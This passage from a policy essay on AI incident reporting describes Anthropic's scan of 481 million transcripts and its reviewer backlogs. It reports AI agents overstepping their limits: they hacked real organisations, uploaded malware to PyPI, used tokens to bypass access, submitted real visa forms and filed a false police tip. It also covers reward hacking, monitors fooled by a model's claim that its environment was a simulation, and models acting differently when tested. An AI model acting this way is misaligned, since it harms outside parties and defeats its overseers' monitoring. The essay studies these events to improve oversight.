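Both offices could publish the number of reports they receive, the hours their reviewers have available and the median wait for a full review. This would show how much spare capacity they have without identifying any company.

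### Four incidents among 481 million transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events, beginning with about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from tests of hacking ability. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July.

The search had missed some transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

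People could not have done this, because reading the flagged transcripts at 10 minutes each would have taken about 850 people a year. Ten minutes is not long for a transcript, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Software can therefore solve the problem of volume, but only if it detects the serious cases. The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but proves little, because a scan that misses half of all serious incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

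Anthropic also found that some of its other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident that concerned the company most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed. The monitors caught the other incidents that Anthropic tested.

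Hospitals have a similar problem when triage staff accept a nurse's note that the patient is fine. But triage staff don't all make the same mistake, whereas a developer may run one monitor on millions of transcripts and could repeat its mistake across them. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour.

People still notice problems that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also warn that frequent alerts leave human operators with a lot of triage.

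### A backlog inside a developer

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the clearest description of reviewers falling behind. Models learn partly by trial and error in *training environments*, which set a task and reward success. If an environment has a flaw, the model may learn to earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic had software to flag such environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag.

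By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and flaws began to appear faster than it could remove or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

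This looks a lot like crowding out, but the flags concerned hazards in training, not near misses. Anthropic also doesn't report whether reviewers made more mistakes when they had more flags, so the dismissals could have had another cause, such as loose criteria, which the company is now tightening. Few safety reviewers have a remedy like the freeze, since a hospital, for example, can't close its wards for a month while staff catch up on incident reports.

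In the case of the four incidents themselves, a large volume of reports doesn't explain why Anthropic took until July to start looking. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, with software, after the tests had finished. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the tests' network logs. As with the helicopter route near Washington, records of the danger existed before anyone put them together.

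### One incident or 746?

A single fault can affect thousands of runs of the same model, so the number of incidents depends heavily on how a regulator counts them. The table shows two ways of counting four events from 2026. For the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests, it uses the 19 unsanctioned actions the institute reported in 10 of 122 runs.

| Event | Grouped by common fault | Counted separately |
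|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 1 | About 700 agents |
| Claude models reach the internet from a partner's tests | 1 | 7 runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission in AISI's tests | 1 | 19 actions |
| A model submits real visa forms instead of practice ones | 1 | 20 applications |
| Total | 4 | About 746 |

Triage would take 40 minutes for the grouped reports and about 124 hours for the separate ones. At the fictional regulator with 400 hours a week, the 700 reports about Hugging Face alone would push two or three harm events out of that week's full reviews. This would be crowding out in the strict sense, caused only by the counting rule.

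The October federal guidance points towards grouping. According to National Law Review, the guidance defines a control incident as covering "one or more" agents, so hundreds of agents acting together can make one incident. The definition doesn't settle how to treat a fault that recurs weeks later, as with the visa forms, which were submitted across May and August.

How incidents are counted could also affect penalties. If a developer failed to report an attack by 700 agents and California counted each agent as a separate incident, the maximum fine would rise from $1 million to $700 million. Fines that large might persuade developers to report everything, as banks do in Takáts's model when fines are heavy.

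Grouping incidents can also hide differences between them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the company's four incidents were a problem in the testing supply chain, not four independent model failures. All four happened in tests from the same partner, which had left the internet connected by mistake. But the models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Mythos 5 carried on despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet.

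If a reviewer filed all of this under "network misconfigured", staff would fix the network and might never examine the behaviour. A better rule would be to accept one report per shared fault and require it to list the number of agents, runs, actions and victims, along with each distinct kind of behaviour. Reviewers would have little to read at triage but could still see when one fault had exposed several problems.

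### How often do agents misbehave?

AISI's test is the only one of these events with a clear number of attempts. Models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. In the worst case, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, an agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer.

Other companies had similar incidents. The Next Web reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The TechRadar writer's own tally puts the true number of incidents at more than 80, and he says that about half of the disclosed ones affected an outside party. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but nobody has published a better count.

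Some of these incidents did not involve hacking tests. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the model that submitted visa forms was supposed to fill in a practice version. When the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model submitted the real form on the government's website. In another test, a model used access tokens from a website's settings file to get map data it could not reach by clicking through the pages. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes Anthropic as saying that such cases had "minimal real-world impact".

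These figures don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Hacking tests also encourage a model to persist and look for ways around obstacles. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely when nobody is asking the model to carry out an attack. It also calculates that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. This is the company's own assessment, though METR is also investigating.

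Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts and calling the danger negligible would be just as misleading. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity to attack anyone outside.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic's alignment researchers point out. When the company recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often, but still at rates it found concerning. They took those actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Such a test may exaggerate what the models would do to real targets, but it would understate the danger if a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

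### Can near misses warn of a catastrophe?

Frontier AI has had few, if any, catastrophes to study, so most of the evidence about how one might happen comes from near misses and smaller harmful incidents. AI regulators therefore have a stronger reason than hospitals to collect reports of both.

The common-cause hypothesis also has some support here. Anthropic attributes its severe incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It had already described milder forms of both. For example, one model had searched for users' passwords and other credentials, and another had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation.

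Developers can test for shared causes by experiment, which hospitals cannot do. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model misbehaved less in the same hacking simulations. This is better evidence than two matching lists of causes because the researchers changed one cause and observed the effect. But they used a high concentration of flawed environments, and the attacks were simulated.

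Reruns can help reviewers judge potential severity. The research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The good outcome may have been luck, and a reviewer who took it as evidence of good behaviour would have made the same mistake as the shuttle managers. Like the nuclear regulator's calculations, reruns estimate how else an event could have ended, but they don't require reviewers to model every safeguard.

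Applying the findings to frontier AI requires good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need, including logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public databases usually lack these details because the information may be sensitive. Even with good records, an incident can be hard to reproduce because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a government workshop. Investigators can therefore learn more from several reruns than from one.

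None of this shows that near misses predict a catastrophe. Nobody has tested whether the faults behind a stray visa form could also contribute to an event that kills 50 people. Anthropic's checks before release did not show that a model could misbehave as badly as Mythos 5 did. Some catastrophes might also follow a path that these incidents don't reveal, which in Hale's terms would put them in a different triangle. For example, a person might use a model to help build a biological weapon without any earlier escape from a test environment.

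Developers might also learn to avoid finding incidents. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of a loophole in US data-breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

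In 2026, Anthropic searched far more widely than any law required and published what it found. But it did so in the weeks after a rival's disclosure, while Congress and the press were watching, and companies may search less thoroughly when they are getting less attention.

A model trained on the alerts it sets off may learn to hide the flagged behaviour instead of stopping it, much as nurses learn to keep quiet if managers punish them. Anthropic adjusted the monitors in its training environments to reduce this risk. The federal guidance advises developers to recover from incidents without making future misbehaviour harder to detect.

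These objections are good reasons not to treat a falling number of near misses as proof of safety, but they are a weaker case against collecting near-miss reports, because a report can be useful even if it predicts nothing. For example, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its logs. If Anthropic had found the January incident when it happened, it could have checked its partner's other tests before three more incidents occurred.

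### Deadlines based on potential severity

The EU's deadlines depend on the harm that occurred. A regulator could base them on potential severity instead, so that reviewers hear about the most dangerous near misses first. But there is no agreed worst case for each type of AI event, so a developer could defend almost any rating.

One way around this is to grade events by which safeguards were left, as the European aviation scheme does. An AI version could grade them by whether the agent got out of its test environment, whether it reached someone else's system, and whether a person or a monitor could still have stopped it. The Mythos 5 incident would get the shortest deadline. A stray visa form would get a longer one, since the agent reached a real system but did little there. An attempt that a filter blocked could wait for a quarterly summary. A regulator should regrade a random sample, because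 developers would be grading their own events.

As with the Hugging Face breach, much of the delay may come before discovery, where a shorter reporting deadline can't help. According to TechRadar, the false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that Anthropic told the police in the week of 9 October, about 80 days after the tip. A 48-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week, while a duty to search the logs of every high-risk test within 30 days could have shortened it by six weeks.

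According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Live monitors have to handle failures that fast, but a short reporting deadline is still useful for warning other developers.

### Aggregate reports

Aggregate reports suit AI better than most sectors because software can easily count events and sort them by type. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found several misconfigured environments that models had used without compromising anything outside them. If near misses had to be reported individually, each of these environments could produce hundreds of nearly identical reports. A reviewer would learn more in a few minutes from a table of faults showing the number of runs affected and the total number of runs.

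Large developers could add this table to the catastrophic-risk summaries they already send California, which would create no new deadline and hardly any extra reading.

Given what went wrong with the stapler spreadsheets, developers should still report every harm event individually, and outsiders should be able to see the totals. Even anonymous totals might reveal which company had a problem, but the companies have already published detailed accounts of embarrassing incidents under their own names, so the case for secrecy is fairly weak, at least for totals.

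An aggregate report also contains only what the monitor recognised. If the monitor accepts a model's claim to be in a simulated environment, a serious event will be missing from the table or appear in a harmless category. Reviewers would need a random sample of raw transcripts, including some the monitor did not flag.

### A confidential voluntary channel

Aviation's confidential reporting system works well, but it has not transferred easily to railways. The US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join one. Competition discourages companies from sharing technical details, and the AI industry has almost no trade unions, which help run some of aviation's other programmes.

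Some reporting channels already exist. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. The federal guidance also invites voluntary reports of near misses.

There are so few frontier developers that reviewers could often guess which one a report came from, so confidentiality offers a company little protection. It would be more valuable to individual engineers, outside testers and victims, who may notice things that a developer doesn't know or would prefer not to report. Most frontier developers would also have to take part, because if one out of five stayed out, reviewers could miss the most important incidents.

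Wei and Heim also warn that reporting systems rarely succeed at both drawing safety lessons and holding companies responsible. A confidential channel for near misses should therefore be separate from the office that imposes fines, as NASA's is, and should supplement mandatory reports of harm events rather than replace them.

### Reviewers to match the reports

Full reviews of AI incidents are likely to take a lot of investigators' time. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially gives METR eight weeks to investigate four incidents. Even one full-time investigator would spend 80 hours per incident, twice the time assumed earlier for a hospital team, and METR will probably need more.

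Suppose incidents continue at the rate of TechRadar's higher tally, about 240 a year. If triage takes an hour per report and a tenth of the incidents get a full review of 320 hours, the office needs about four and a half full-time people. If it fully reviews every incident, it needs 43 people. The hours per review and the share selected are guesses, but the comparison shows that careful selection would save far more time than cutting the number of reports. Rejecting half of the 240 reports before triage would save at most 120 hours, less than half the time one full review takes.

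Qualified staff may be harder to find than money. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. A state office can't reassign people on that scale when reports surge, so it needs spare capacity in advance or an arrangement to borrow outside experts.

New York could pay for this through its planned charge on large developers, which is meant to cover the cost of its programme. The charge should depend on a company's size, not on how many reports it files. Takáts suggested a fee per report to discourage weak reports, but in AI such a fee would fall most heavily on the developer that searched its logs most thoroughly and would reward one that never searched them.
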